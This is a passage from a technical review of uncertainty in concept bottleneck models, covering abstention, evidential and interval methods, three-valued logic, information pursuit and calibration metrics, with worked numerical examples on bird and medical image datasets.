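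A second test gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions that the models had skipped, about 66% of the answers were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. If the models answered at random whenever they lacked the answer, they could answer about a third of these questions (0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66). The models therefore abstained on some questions they could answer, but the other two-thirds of their abstentions may have been justified.

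Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The models apparently treated any third option beside "true" and "false" as a way to decline, but they picked "Unknown" much more often for questions that had no answer. The effect was weaker in larger instruction-tuned models, and adding "Unknown" to questions with four options made little difference.

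Ling and colleagues tested only text, but whether a concept is present is more like a true-or-false question than one with four options. Developers who use a language model to label concepts could repeat the experiment by removing the "unknown" option and checking the forced answers against known labels. If those answers are no more accurate than guessing from the base rate, the abstentions were probably justified.

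Vision-language models can also make the opposite mistake. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object from an image and asked models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models often reported it as visible. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured abstention on spatial questions made unanswerable by occlusion. Some models abstained often, but on many answerable questions, while others abstained rarely and missed most of the unanswerable ones. No model exceeded 55% on both the share of its abstentions that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions it abstained on.

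The wording of the question also matters. *VB* (2026) tests whether models distinguish "visible" from "present", and lets them abstain when a person could not reliably answer from the photograph. For the bird in the grass, we could first ask the model whether the legs are visible, and ask about their colour only if it says yes. "Cannot tell" would then mean that the legs are not visible, but the results of *MissingBench-Verified* suggest that the model will often be wrong about visibility.

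## How the final prediction uses a concept that could not be judged

A model can distinguish hidden legs from red ones at the concept layer and still treat them alike in the final prediction. This happens whenever the task predictor receives only an average score for each concept.

evi-CEM, the evidential model by Gao and colleagues, mixes a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors with equal weights both when there is no evidence and when the evidence is evenly divided. The task predictor does not receive the uncertainty mass u, which would distinguish the two cases. The two vectors depend on the image, so they may contain some information about how much evidence there was. But training does not require the task predictor to use that information, and a reader couldn't tell if it did. Adding a third vector for "unknown", and weighting the three by belief, disbelief and uncertainty mass, would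 pass the difference to the task predictor.

CREDENCE, the model with five concept heads, has the same gap, because Mukherjee and colleagues compute the label from the heads' mean output. They use the intervals and the ambiguity signal only afterwards, to help decide what to do with the case.

### Five ways to use a score of one half

Suppose a bird's legs are the only clue to whether it belongs to a certain species, and the probability that it does is σ(4c), where c is 1 for buff legs and 0 for other legs. That probability is 0.98 if the legs are buff and 0.50 if they are not. The table shows what happens when the concept score is 0.5, either because there is no evidence or because each side has nine units of evidence.

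| Method | No evidence, interval [0, 1] | Divided evidence, interval [0.45, 0.55] |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mean score into the formula | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average over "present" and "absent" | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average over sampled scores | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Put both ends of the interval into the formula | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Average over "present" and "absent" at both ends | 0.50 to 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.77 |

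Putting the mean into the formula gives σ(2) = 0.88, which would be right for a bird whose legs were half buff. A real bird's legs are either buff or not, so if both are equally likely, the probability of the species is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.74. With a bias of −2 instead, both methods give 0.50, and with a bias of −4, using the mean gives a probability that is too low. A task predictor trained on predicted scores instead of true concept values can learn weights that partly compensate for the error.

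Averaging over "present" and "absent" gives the right probability but still doesn't distinguish missing from conflicting evidence, because the result depends only on the mean score. It also becomes impractical with many concepts, since 112 yes-or-no concepts have about 5 × 10³³ combinations. Developers can sample a few hundred combinations at random instead. But if they sample each concept separately, some of the sampled birds will have legs that are both buff and black, so they need a model of how the concepts occur together. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) carries concept uncertainty through to the label to decide when the model should abstain. It then has a person confirm the concepts most likely to let the model make a prediction.

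The third row shows the result of drawing scores from the Beta distribution and putting each one into the formula. The two cases now differ, but only because the logistic function is nonlinear. With a bias of −2, both would be 0.50 again. Kim and colleagues' probabilistic model similarly samples a point from each concept's region.

Intervals separate the two cases. Without evidence, the probability of the species could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.98, so a reader can see that the legs would make a large difference. But putting both ends of the interval into the formula repeats the error of the first row. For divided evidence, it gives 0.86 to 0.90, which excludes the correct value of 0.74. The last row avoids this error by averaging over "present" and "absent" for each probability in the interval.

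#### Intervals with many concepts

For a linear task predictor, Mukherjee and colleagues calculate each label's lowest possible score by taking the lower end of the interval for every concept with a positive weight and the upper end for every concept with a negative weight. They reverse these choices to get the highest possible score. The bounds are exact, but the score reaches them only if every concept is at the extreme end of its interval at once. With 112 concepts, weights of 0.5 in size and intervals only 0.1 wide, the bounds are 5.6 apart. If they are centred on zero, they correspond to probabilities of 0.06 and 0.94.

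Comparing the bounds of different labels can also make a prediction look uncertain when it isn't. Suppose that species A has a score of 4p and species B a score of 3p − 0.5, where p is the probability of buff legs. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, A's score ranges from 0 to 4 and B's from −0.5 to 2.5, so the ranges overlap. But A's score is higher by p + 0.5 for every p, so the hidden legs cannot change which species scores higher. A decision rule called maximality, which Mukherjee and colleagues mention as an option, compares the labels at each possible value of p and would keep only A.

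#### Leaving the concept out

Masking removes an uncertain concept from the task predictor's input. Replacing the concept with 0 doesn't remove it if 0 already means "absent". In the example, the task predictor would then give a probability of 0.50, the same as for a bird whose legs are plainly not buff. Coding "present" as 1, "absent" as −1 and "missing" as 0 gives a missing concept the same value as one that is equally likely to be present or absent. The task predictor therefore needs a separate input that marks which concepts are available, and training on incomplete lists of concepts.

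A well-trained task predictor then uses what the remaining concepts imply. If half of all birds with the same visible features have buff legs, the probability in the example is again 0.74. If only one in twenty do, it is 0.52. Masking discards the concept predictor's guess about the hidden legs, which can be an advantage because, if that guess came from plumage already in the concept list, using both would count the same evidence twice.

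### Rules with a third truth value

Some task predictors use rules instead of weights, such as "if the legs are buff and the throat is white, it is species A". Rounding the hidden legs to "absent" would rule the species out. The logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic keeps them as "unknown". *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) defines it with the order false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" leaves "unknown" unchanged. This is the table for "and":

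| | White throat: true | White throat: unknown | White throat: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buff legs: true** | True | Unknown | False |
| **Buff legs: unknown** | Unknown | Unknown | False |
| **Buff legs: false** | False | False | False |

If the bird in the grass has a dark throat, the rule is false whatever colour its legs are. If it has a white throat, the rule is unknown. In Dmitri Bochvar's logic, one undefined part makes the whole formula undefined, even if another part is false. *A Logical 3-valued Semantics for Nondeterministic Choice* (2026) calls Bochvar's third value "infectious" and describes Kleene's as a lack of information. Kleene's version suits hidden legs, while Bochvar's would suit a question that makes no sense for the input, such as the leg colour of a snake.

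In Kleene's logic, new information also cannot change an answer that is already true or false. *Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (2020) states this as a basic property of its formulas. If a rule is true or false while the legs are unknown, a second photograph that shows the legs will not change that result. An average does not guarantee this, because finding out whether one concept is present can move a label's probability in either direction.

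Developers can apply these rules with ordinary software. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*, Arora and Rao (2017) checked computer systems with unfinished parts by running an ordinary two-valued checker twice, with every unknown set to false in the first run and to true in the second. The requirement is true if it holds in the first run, false if it fails in the second, and unknown otherwise. Statements containing "not" need the opposite settings, so Arora and Rao replaced each one with a new variable.

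The drawback is that the logic sometimes gives "unknown" when the answer is certain. "The legs are buff or the legs are not buff" comes out as unknown if the leg colour is unknown, because each half is evaluated separately. Trying both possibilities would show that the statement is always true, but trying every combination takes 2ⁿ runs for n unknown concepts. A single "unknown" value also fails to distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Arora and Rao note that some applications may need two extra values, one for incomplete information and one for inconsistent information.

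Neural networks can learn this logic too. *THEIA* (2026) describes one that was over 99% accurate on each of 12 rules involving "unknown". But accurate logic doesn't help if the concept predictor has already labelled hidden legs "absent" instead of "unknown".

### Going around the concepts

The Sidecar model by Lockhart and colleagues does not use uncertain concepts. When no concept reaches its cut-off, a switch bypasses the task predictor, and the label comes from a second output of the concept predictor.

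In one of their tests, the task was to decide whether a small photograph showed something alive, using ten concepts such as "frog" and "truck". They removed a growing share of the concept labels from the training data.

| Concept labels removed | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, Sidecar | Predictions with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 96.4% | 65.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 95.9% | 42.3% |
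| 50% | 84.3% | 95.6% | 11.0% |
| 75% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The ordinary concept bottleneck model ended up less accurate than a program that always answers "alive", which would be right for six of the ten kinds of object. The Sidecar model lost almost no accuracy, but an ordinary network with no concepts scored 95.4%. By the last row, the Sidecar model had essentially become that network, since it took 99.5% of its answers straight from the image.

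Those answers give the reader no reasons and no concepts to correct. A single high score also sends every concept to the task predictor, including those the image does not show. For a bird with hidden legs, a more useful design would leave out the leg concepts and keep those for the visible wings.

### Asking about one concept at a time

Information pursuit checks concepts one at a time, much as a doctor examines a patient. A network called the querier picks a concept, the concept predictor predicts "yes" or "no", and a classifier updates the diagnosis. The querier keeps picking concepts based on the answers so far until the classifier is confident enough.

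*Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a prediction can go wrong when it uses a concept that could not be judged. Abnormal lymph nodes are a useful sign of bowel cancer, so the querier learns to query that concept early. If the scan doesn't show any lymph nodes, the concept predictor still outputs "yes" or "no", and the classifier gives that output the same weight as a clear observation.

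The first remedy, EUAV-IP, hides answers from the classifier when their uncertainty is above a threshold. The second, IUAV-IP, gives the querier the uncertainty of every concept so that it can learn which ones to avoid. IUAV-IP also adds a training penalty for choosing concepts that the predictor gets wrong, and it stops querying only when the classifier's confidence is high and stable. The table gives the accuracy on three datasets. The ideal version uses only correctly predicted concepts, which would be impossible in practice.

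| Dataset | All concepts | EUAV-IP | IUAV-IP | Ideal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 81.2% | 83.5% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Breast ultrasound | 86.5% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Knee X-rays | 52.6% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 71.8% |

Hiding uncertain answers made the knee diagnoses slightly worse, so the useful evidence a mask removes can outweigh the errors it removes. IUAV-IP did better on all three datasets, and on skin lesions it needed only about 24 of the 38 concepts.

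It is less clear that the uncertainty values caused the improvement. Without the penalty and the new stopping rule, IUAV-IP scored 82.2% on skin lesions and 53.1% on knees, barely better than using every concept. Adding either one alone changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points on these two datasets, and the large gains appeared only with both. The experiment varied only the penalty and the stopping rule, so it does not show how well they would work without the uncertainty values.

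The uncertainty measure also has a weakness that affects the lymph-node example. The researchers run the concept predictor many times with dropout and add the average of p(1 − p) to the variance of p, where p is the score from each run. They describe these as the aleatoric and epistemic parts. If m is the average score, the sum simplifies to

m(1 − m),

so it contains nothing beyond the average score. If abnormal lymph nodes are present in 5% of patients and the predictor outputs 0.05 when it cannot see any, the uncertainty is 0.0475, compared with a maximum of 0.25. The model would probably treat the answer "no" as reliable. This is the same problem as with rare buff legs.

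### ReCAP and the reliability of an explanation

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) lets the concept predictor answer each question with "present", "absent" or an abstention, and takes all three into account when choosing what to ask.

To choose, it measures the remaining doubt about the diagnosis as

G = 1 − Σ p(y)²,

the probability that two diagnoses drawn at random from the current distribution differ. G is 0.5 for two equally likely diagnoses and 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. For every concept not yet asked about, the system predicts how likely each answer is and how much doubt would remain. It then asks about the concept with the lowest value of

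Σ p(answer)³ × G(after that answer).

This rule is meant to separate cases with different diagnoses, so it can identify two findings that are useless alone but decisive together. It is also meant to give low priority to concepts on which the predictor will probably abstain, but it does so only when abstentions are common. Suppose that two diagnoses are equally likely, that "present" and "absent" are equally likely answers, and that either answer would make one diagnosis 90% likely. If the predictor always answers, the value is 0.045, where lower is better. If it abstains 60% of the time, the value rises to 0.111 and the concept drops in the ranking. But if it abstains one time in three, the value falls to 0.032, so the concept ranks above an otherwise identical one that the predictor always judges. This happens because the cube favours questions with several evenly likely outcomes, and an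 abstention counts as one of them.

ReCAP had a related weakness in simulations. When two evenly split concepts were pure noise, it still selected one of them for its first question. After two questions, it was 23.5 percentage points less accurate than a method that always selects the most informative question. When the same two concepts were decisive together, ReCAP was more accurate, at 79.9% against 69.8%.

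#### What the guarantee covers

ReCAP chooses one question at a time without planning ahead. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of questions, this achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reduction in ReCAP's measure of unresolved cases. If the learned estimates of each question's value are off by at most ε, the guarantee for k questions weakens by up to 2kε. In a knee X-ray test with abstentions turned off, where the researchers could compute the best strategy, ReCAP achieved at least 98.9% of the optimum.

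The guarantee compares strategies that all use the same concept predictor. It doesn't ensure that the concepts or the diagnosis are right, or that the system will reach a given level of confidence within k questions. It applies before the final pruning step, which removes concepts from the explanation if the diagnosis barely changes without them.

#### Correct diagnoses for wrong reasons

Reliability here means the share of cases whose explanation contains no wrong concept. ReCAP averaged 84.7% over five medical datasets, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier method, an older form of information pursuit. Its diagnoses were also slightly more accurate, at 85.8% compared with 83.8%. Of ReCAP's correct diagnoses, 9.6% relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with 27.1% for the earlier method.

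Short explanations have a large advantage on this measure. If each concept has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an explanation with two concepts is free of errors 90% of the time, and one with five concepts only 77% of the time. ReCAP's explanations had 2.0 concepts on average, and the earlier method's had 4.7. In a simulation without abstentions, ReCAP's individual concepts were wrong slightly more often, so its explanations were more reliable only because they were shorter. On real images, length was only part of the reason. For blood cells, ReCAP stayed above 90% at every length from two to ten concepts, while the other methods generally got worse as they used more.

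On breast ultrasound, abstaining on uncertain concepts also cut the error rate from 23.3% to 9.6%, but left only 60% of the answers. A system that refused every question would never state a wrong concept, so the error rate needs to be reported with the number of refusals, as the researchers acknowledge. When comparing explanations before and after pruning, they also leave out cases in which the predictor refused every question.

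On one set of skin images, pruning raised reliability from 65.0% to 80.8%. But pruning can also remove a wrong answer from the explanation without undoing its effect, because that answer may already have determined which question came next.

### Telling a language model how certain the evidence is

A general-purpose language model can also act as the task predictor. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh, 2026) gave three language models, with no extra training, lists of attributes and asked them to identify a bird species, a type of place or a malignant skin lesion. Each test had two versions with the same lists, but one also stated how certain the source was about each attribute.

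The certainty information improved every result in the main comparison. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the classes, rose by 2.0 to 7.8 points for birds, 5.9 to 26.2 for places and 0.3 to 9.1 for skin lesions. For models that also received the bird photographs, the change was much smaller, between −0.1 and 2.1 points.

The researchers then tested whether the models matched each score to its attribute. They shuffled each place's attributes and either omitted the scores, attached the correct ones, or swapped them among the attributes.

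| Model | No scores | Correct scores | Swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 39.0 | 65.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 68.0 | 54.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.5 | 64.4 | 46.9 |

Correct scores clearly gave the best results, so the models used the link between value and attribute. The order of the list also helped them. Without scores, Phi-4's result was 81.8 when the attributes were listed from best to worst match, but 38.5 when they were in random order.

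The results for places are weaker evidence about uncertainty than they seem. Each list contained the ten best-matching attributes out of 20, even if some matched the image poorly. Without scores, the language model had no information about which of the ten were probably absent. The scores therefore supplied part of the concept values themselves, and leaving out the poor matches might have helped too. The test set also had only 80 images.

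The bird test is closer to ordinary concept uncertainty because it used annotators' ratings of "guessing", "probably" and "definitely". But the lists contained only attributes that annotators had marked as present. A list could omit buff legs because the bird's legs were hidden or because they were red, so the experiment does not show whether a language model would treat "not visible" differently from "absent".

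### When "cannot tell" gives away the label

Passing uncertainty to the task predictor creates a new risk, because the predictor can infer the label from which concepts could not be judged. Suppose the legs are out of view in 80% of duck photographs, where the duck is usually swimming, and in 20% of sparrow photographs. "Legs not visible" then favours duck over sparrow by four to one, although it gives no information about what the legs look like.

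This pattern can be legitimate evidence if ducks are also swimming in the photographs the model is used on. It is much more dangerous when it comes from how the data were collected. In the knee study that Koh and colleagues used, radiologists left most findings unassessed in people who never showed clear signs of the disease. If developers recorded those findings as "not assessed" instead of zero, that value would reveal that the knee was grade 0 or 1. A model could score well by predicting who had been assessed, then fail in a clinic that assesses everyone.

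Ordinary concept scores can also carry hidden information. Lockhart and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model used only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4" to decide whether digits were odd or even. It did much better than chance even though the training images contained no 3s or 4s, so the scores must have carried other information about the digits. Lockhart and colleagues prevent this by rounding the scores to yes or no before training the task predictor. Adding a mask or an exact uncertainty value after the rounding could reintroduce such information.

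Hiding the uncertainty values from the classifier is not enough to prevent this. In IUAV-IP, the classifier receives only questions and answers, but the querier receives the uncertainty of every concept, including those it never queries. It could learn to select the question about scaly skin whenever the overall pattern of uncertainty suggests cancer. The classifier would then get more information from the choice of question than from the answer.

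ReCAP restricts this route. It chooses questions using only the answers and refusals so far, and its diagnostic network treats a refused concept as if nobody had asked about it. Refusals can still affect which question comes next, so the list of questions may reveal something about them. Removing refusals also loses information, because they are sometimes evidence about the diagnosis. The proofs allow for such evidence, but the diagnostic network cannot use it directly.

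Developers can check for the problem by training a classifier only on which concepts are missing. If it predicts the label better than the base rates, they need to find out why those concepts are missing and whether the reason will still hold where people use the model. If they decide to let the model use this pattern, the explanation should list "legs not visible" as a reason for the label, so that readers can judge whether it is a good one.

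## Testing whether concept uncertainty can be trusted

An explanation that lists "legs not visible" is useful only if the model gives that warning when the legs are hidden. Most published evaluations of concept uncertainty test the calibration of the concept scores instead.

### Measuring calibration for one concept

A model is calibrated for "buff legs" if 30% of the birds it scores 0.3 have buff legs, and likewise for every other score. Few photographs share the same score, so researchers have to group photographs with similar scores. The table lists five photographs in order of score, where an outcome of 1 means the bird has buff legs.

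| Score | Outcome | Outcome minus score | Running total divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | −0.08 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins and takes the gap between the average score and the share of positive outcomes in each. It then averages the gaps, usually weighted by the number of photographs in each bin. For these five photographs, ECE is 0.08 with one bin, 0.16 with two equal bins and 0.24 with four. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes this sensitivity to the bins as one of the most common complaints about ECE. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a wide bin, while a narrow bin can hold so few photographs that chance alone produces a gap.

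The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, is 0.232 here. A model that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. The Brier score needs no bins, and it also improves when scores better separate present from absent concepts.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend a measure based on the running total in the last column. For n photographs in order of score, with scores S and outcomes R, the total after k photographs is

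C_k = (1/n) Σ (R_j − S_j), summed over the first k photographs.

If the model is calibrated, this total stays close to zero. The cumulative calibration error is the highest total minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. Here it is 0.12 − (−0.10) = 0.22. It equals the largest total error over any run of neighbouring scores.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also derive that, for a perfectly calibrated model and a large sample, chance alone produces an average error of about 1.6 × √(Σ S(1 − S))/n. The formula gives 0.29 for the five photographs, so an error of 0.22 is no sign of a problem. For the roughly 5,800 test photographs in CUB, the average error from chance should be at most about 0.01.

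According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the cumulative measure can separate calibrated from miscalibrated classifiers in tests on synthetic data as the sample grows, while ECE cannot. The choice of measure may matter less when ranking ways to recalibrate a model. In an image-recognition comparison that the review describes, several measures, including ECE and the Brier score, ranked the best methods similarly.

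### How rare concepts flatter a model

Suppose a concept is present in 2% of photographs and a model always gives it a score of 0. The model misses every case, yet its ECE and Brier score are both only 0.02. If a list has 100 such concepts and 12 common ones with an ECE of 0.20 each, the average ECE is about 0.04. The average alone would not reveal that the model is badly wrong about the concepts that vary most.

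A model that always outputs the base rate does even better. If it scores every photograph 0.02 for this concept, its ECE is 0, although it has learned nothing from any image. In a similar example from Pavlovic, seven of ten animals are cats, and a model that always predicts "cat" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

A model that always predicts a concept's base rate can have a low Brier score, so the score alone does not reveal the problem. With a base rate of 2%, this model scores 0.0196, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A model that scores 0.0186 has removed only 5% of the base-rate model's error. Developers should therefore report the score for each concept separately, next to the score from always predicting its base rate.

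### Calibration results for concept models

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which links concepts through a joint normal distribution, reports both ECE and Brier scores, averaged over ten training runs. On CUB, its main version had an ECE of 1.85%, compared with 2.44% for an ordinary model and 3.25% for a concept embedding model. The Brier scores, in the same order, were 3.64%, 3.93% and 4.04%. On CIFAR-10, where a vision-language model supplied the concept labels, the ECE was 2.22%, compared with 4.93% for the ordinary model.

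Brier scores need to be compared with a simple baseline. On the paper's synthetic data, the main version lowered the score from 28.8% to 25.6%, which is still worse than the 25% that always answering 0.5 would have scored. Only one of the five models compared did better than 25%.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) studies models that get their concepts from a vision-language model and need few expert labels. The paper's own model, VH-CBM, represents each image with a pretrained network and predicts each concept with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process infers a concept from labelled images with similar representations, and its uncertainty grows as those images become less similar. The labelling budget was equivalent to 340 fully annotated images.

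The table gives the cumulative calibration error of the concept scores, averaged over concepts. LaBo uses the similarity between an image and a text description as the concept score. The linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the same image representations and labelling budget as VH-CBM.

| Model | CUB birds | Celebrity faces | Skin lesions | Synthetic 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
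| Ordinary model, all labels | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| VH-CBM | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

VH-CBM is clearly well calibrated, but some of the baselines it was compared with are weak. LaBo's similarities were never meant to be probabilities, and the ordinary model's figures are odd. On the synthetic shapes, the ordinary model's concept F1 was 0.99, so nearly all its answers were right, but an error of 0.38 would require absent concepts to score about 0.44 on average. On CUB, its ECE was 0.32, while *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 0.0244 for the ordinary model. The two papers weight the bins differently, but that can't explain the large cumulative error, so the scores were probably on different scales. The linear probe is a fairer baseline, and VH-CBM had a large advantage over it on birds and faces.

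Even a calibration error of 0.02 is no better than the base-rate model would achieve. Estimating the base rate of a typical bird concept from 340 images would give an error of about 0.02, and assigning that estimate to every photograph would produce about the same calibration error. VH-CBM's concept AUC of at least 0.92 on CUB is better evidence for it, since the base-rate model would score 0.5.

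Mukherjee and colleagues found that, on text data, training CREDENCE's ambiguity head on annotators' "unknown" answers lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.078 to 0.041. The reason is unclear, because that head has its own parameters and the final label depends on the other heads.

### Why calibration cannot reveal ignorance

All three measures use only the scores and the labels, so replacing a model's uncertainty mass with random numbers would not change its ECE, Brier score or cumulative error. If two models both give hidden legs a score of 0.05, but only one also outputs a high uncertainty mass to indicate that it had no evidence, no calibration measure will distinguish them. Conformal coverage has the same limitation.

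With CUB's species-level labels, the measures can even give a better score to a model that doesn't report its uncertainty. If a bird's legs are hidden and labelled "buff", a model that infers the colour from the plumage and outputs a probability of 1.0 gets a perfect Brier score for this concept, while one that outputs 0.5 because the legs aren't visible gets a penalty of 0.25.

A test of ignorance has to compare cases in which the evidence differs, and check the uncertainty signal itself.

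### Hiding the evidence

The most direct test is to cover a bird's legs in a photo with a patch and see whether uncertainty rises for the leg concepts but stays the same for the concepts describing the visible wings. Covering an equal area of background shows how much of the change comes from the patch itself.

Penaloza and colleagues ran part of this test in a paper on noisy concept labels, which introduces a training method called concept preference optimization (CPO). For each concept, CPO samples an answer from the model's predictions and updates the model only if that answer differs from the label. An ordinary loss updates the model every time, so the model learns more from wrong labels.

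One example shows a bird with white underparts. The ordinary model gave this concept a score of 1.00. When a block covered the underparts, the score fell to 0.01, but the uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.00 to 0.04. The model went from a confident "present" to a confident "absent" because the evidence was hidden. The CPO model's score fell from 0.71 to 0.53, and its uncertainty rose from 0.82 to 1.00.

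For the quantitative test, Penaloza and colleagues placed random blocks of three sizes on all of CUB's training images and recorded how uncertainty changed for concepts that each model had predicted correctly. Uncertainty rose fairly consistently for the ordinary model and the CPO model, with only a modest difference between them. The uncertainty of ProbCBM, which represents concepts as regions, barely changed in response to the blocks and seemed to vary at random.

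This contradicts Kim and colleagues, who found that ProbCBM responded to covered images more often than other models. The two tests differ in several ways:

- Kim and colleagues covered the centre of test images, whereas Penaloza and colleagues placed blocks at random on training images, whose labels the models may have partly memorised.
- Penaloza and colleagues trained ProbCBM's two halves together instead of one after the other, and kept the original settings for its extra parameters.
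- They measured uncertainty by the product of the variances, while Kim and colleagues used the sixteenth root of that product. Both measures rise and fall together, but the product can make a large change look tiny. If the root rises from 50% to 75% of its maximum, the product rises from 0.002% to 1%.

Running both tests on the same trained model would show which difference matters. Until someone does, ProbCBM's response to hidden evidence is in doubt.

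Penaloza and colleagues also report that ProbCBM often has low uncertainty about visually unclear concepts. For one bird labelled as having grey legs, ProbCBM gives that concept a score of 0.00 with an uncertainty of only 0.09, while the ordinary model gives it 0.50. This is weaker evidence than the blocking test, because the researchers chose each example by picking the concept one of the models was most uncertain about. The other models will usually look more confident on a concept chosen that way.

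CPO's higher uncertainty needs care as well. Its updates equal the ordinary ones multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. If a concept is present in a share q of look-alike images, the updates for "present" and "absent" balance at a score s where

q(1 − s)² = (1 − q)s², or s/(1 − s) = √(q/(1 − q)).

Ignoring the effect of the final label, a concept present in 5% of these images therefore gets a score of about 0.19 instead of 0.05, so the score is poorly calibrated. Penaloza and colleagues measure uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the score, rescaled to a maximum of 1. The higher score raises this uncertainty from 0.19 to 0.61. The increase may help with rare hidden concepts, but the method raises uncertainty in the same way when the legs are visible and the labels are noisy. The measure also cannot distinguish ignorance from conflict, because it depends only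 on the score.

The test did not check whether uncertainty rose only for the covered concept. Averaged over all images, the ordinary model's increases in uncertainty were concentrated in a few concepts, while CPO's were more evenly spread. Penaloza and colleagues consider the even spread better, but a model that became unsure about every concept whenever any part was covered would also produce an even spread.

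### Adding training data

Developers can test whether epistemic uncertainty falls with more data by training the same model on 10%, 30% and 100% of the images and measuring its uncertainty on a fixed set of test photographs. The uncertainty should shrink for the red legs visible on the rock. For the legs hidden in the grass, a model that reports missing evidence should still report it after training on more images of other birds.

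Shen and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty barely fell with more training data in evidential networks that classify whole images, as the objection to these networks' losses predicts. No comparable result exists for evidential concept models, ProbCBM or CREDENCE.

Debole and colleagues came close to running this test. They increased the labelling budget from 40 to 340 images in steps, but tracked concept accuracy instead of uncertainty. They also used VH-CBM's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label next. If that uncertainty shows where the model lacks data, choosing this way should work better than labelling at random. With CLIP as the image network, it raised the final concept F1 by 1 to 3 points over random choice. With DINO, it made no difference on one dataset and lowered F1 by 2 to 4 points on the other three. Each result is an average of only three runs, so the advantage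 is uncertain at best.

### Using "not visible" labels as the correct answer

CUB records which attributes annotators could not see. A model's uncertainty should be higher for concepts marked "not visible" than for those marked "definitely". This comparison is most informative among concepts with similar low scores, such as 0.03 to 0.07, because the scores then do little to separate the two groups. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the model's uncertainty is no better than chance at distinguishing hidden legs from legs that are clearly not buff.

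Penaloza and colleagues instead used these certainty codes to test resistance to wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the training labels marked "definitely", rising in steps to 40% of those marked "not visible". CPO kept species accuracy at 79.3%, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary loss. The experiment does not show whether either model was more uncertain about parts that workers could not see.

The nearest result comes from text. Mukherjee and colleagues split both CREDENCE's ambiguity signal and the rate of "unknown" answers at the median, and measured how well the two agreed. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.31 for food, 0.44 for service, 0.52 for ambiance and 0.61 for noise, with an average of 0.47. If both splits are even, that average means the two agree in about 74% of cases. The signal is useful but far from reliable, especially for food, the aspect that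 reviewers mention most often.

### Trying unfamiliar inputs

A model trained on images of live birds should have higher uncertainty for museum specimens, drawings or birds from another continent. The test should include unfamiliar images in which the concept is plainly visible. Otherwise, an uncertainty estimate that rises only when parts are hidden could pass.

Researchers have often tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images in classifiers that predict a single label, including evidential ones, but hardly ever in concept models. Kim and colleagues ran a mild version of this test on ProbCBM and found that its uncertainty increased when they shifted the colours of photographs. VH-CBM's Gaussian process is designed so that its uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar images, provided that the pretrained network places them far from the labelled ones.

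### Error against the share of concepts answered

Developers can also sort concept predictions by uncertainty, withhold the least certain ones, and plot the error rate of the rest against the share kept. If 80 of 1,000 predictions are wrong but only 10 of the most certain 500 are, withholding the other 500 cuts the error rate from 8% to 2%. Withholding 500 at random would leave it at about 8%.

A fair baseline ranks predictions by how close their scores are to 0 or 1, since every model provides these scores. A separate uncertainty signal is useful only if it gives fewer errors when the same share of predictions is kept. Even then, it may detect mistakes without detecting missing evidence, because the test counts a correct guess about hidden legs as a success.

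Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured a related link between uncertainty and error. They trained five separate concept predictors on CUB and split the predictors' uncertainty into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the five predictions. The epistemic part, which measures disagreement among the predictors, is the entropy of the mean prediction minus that average.

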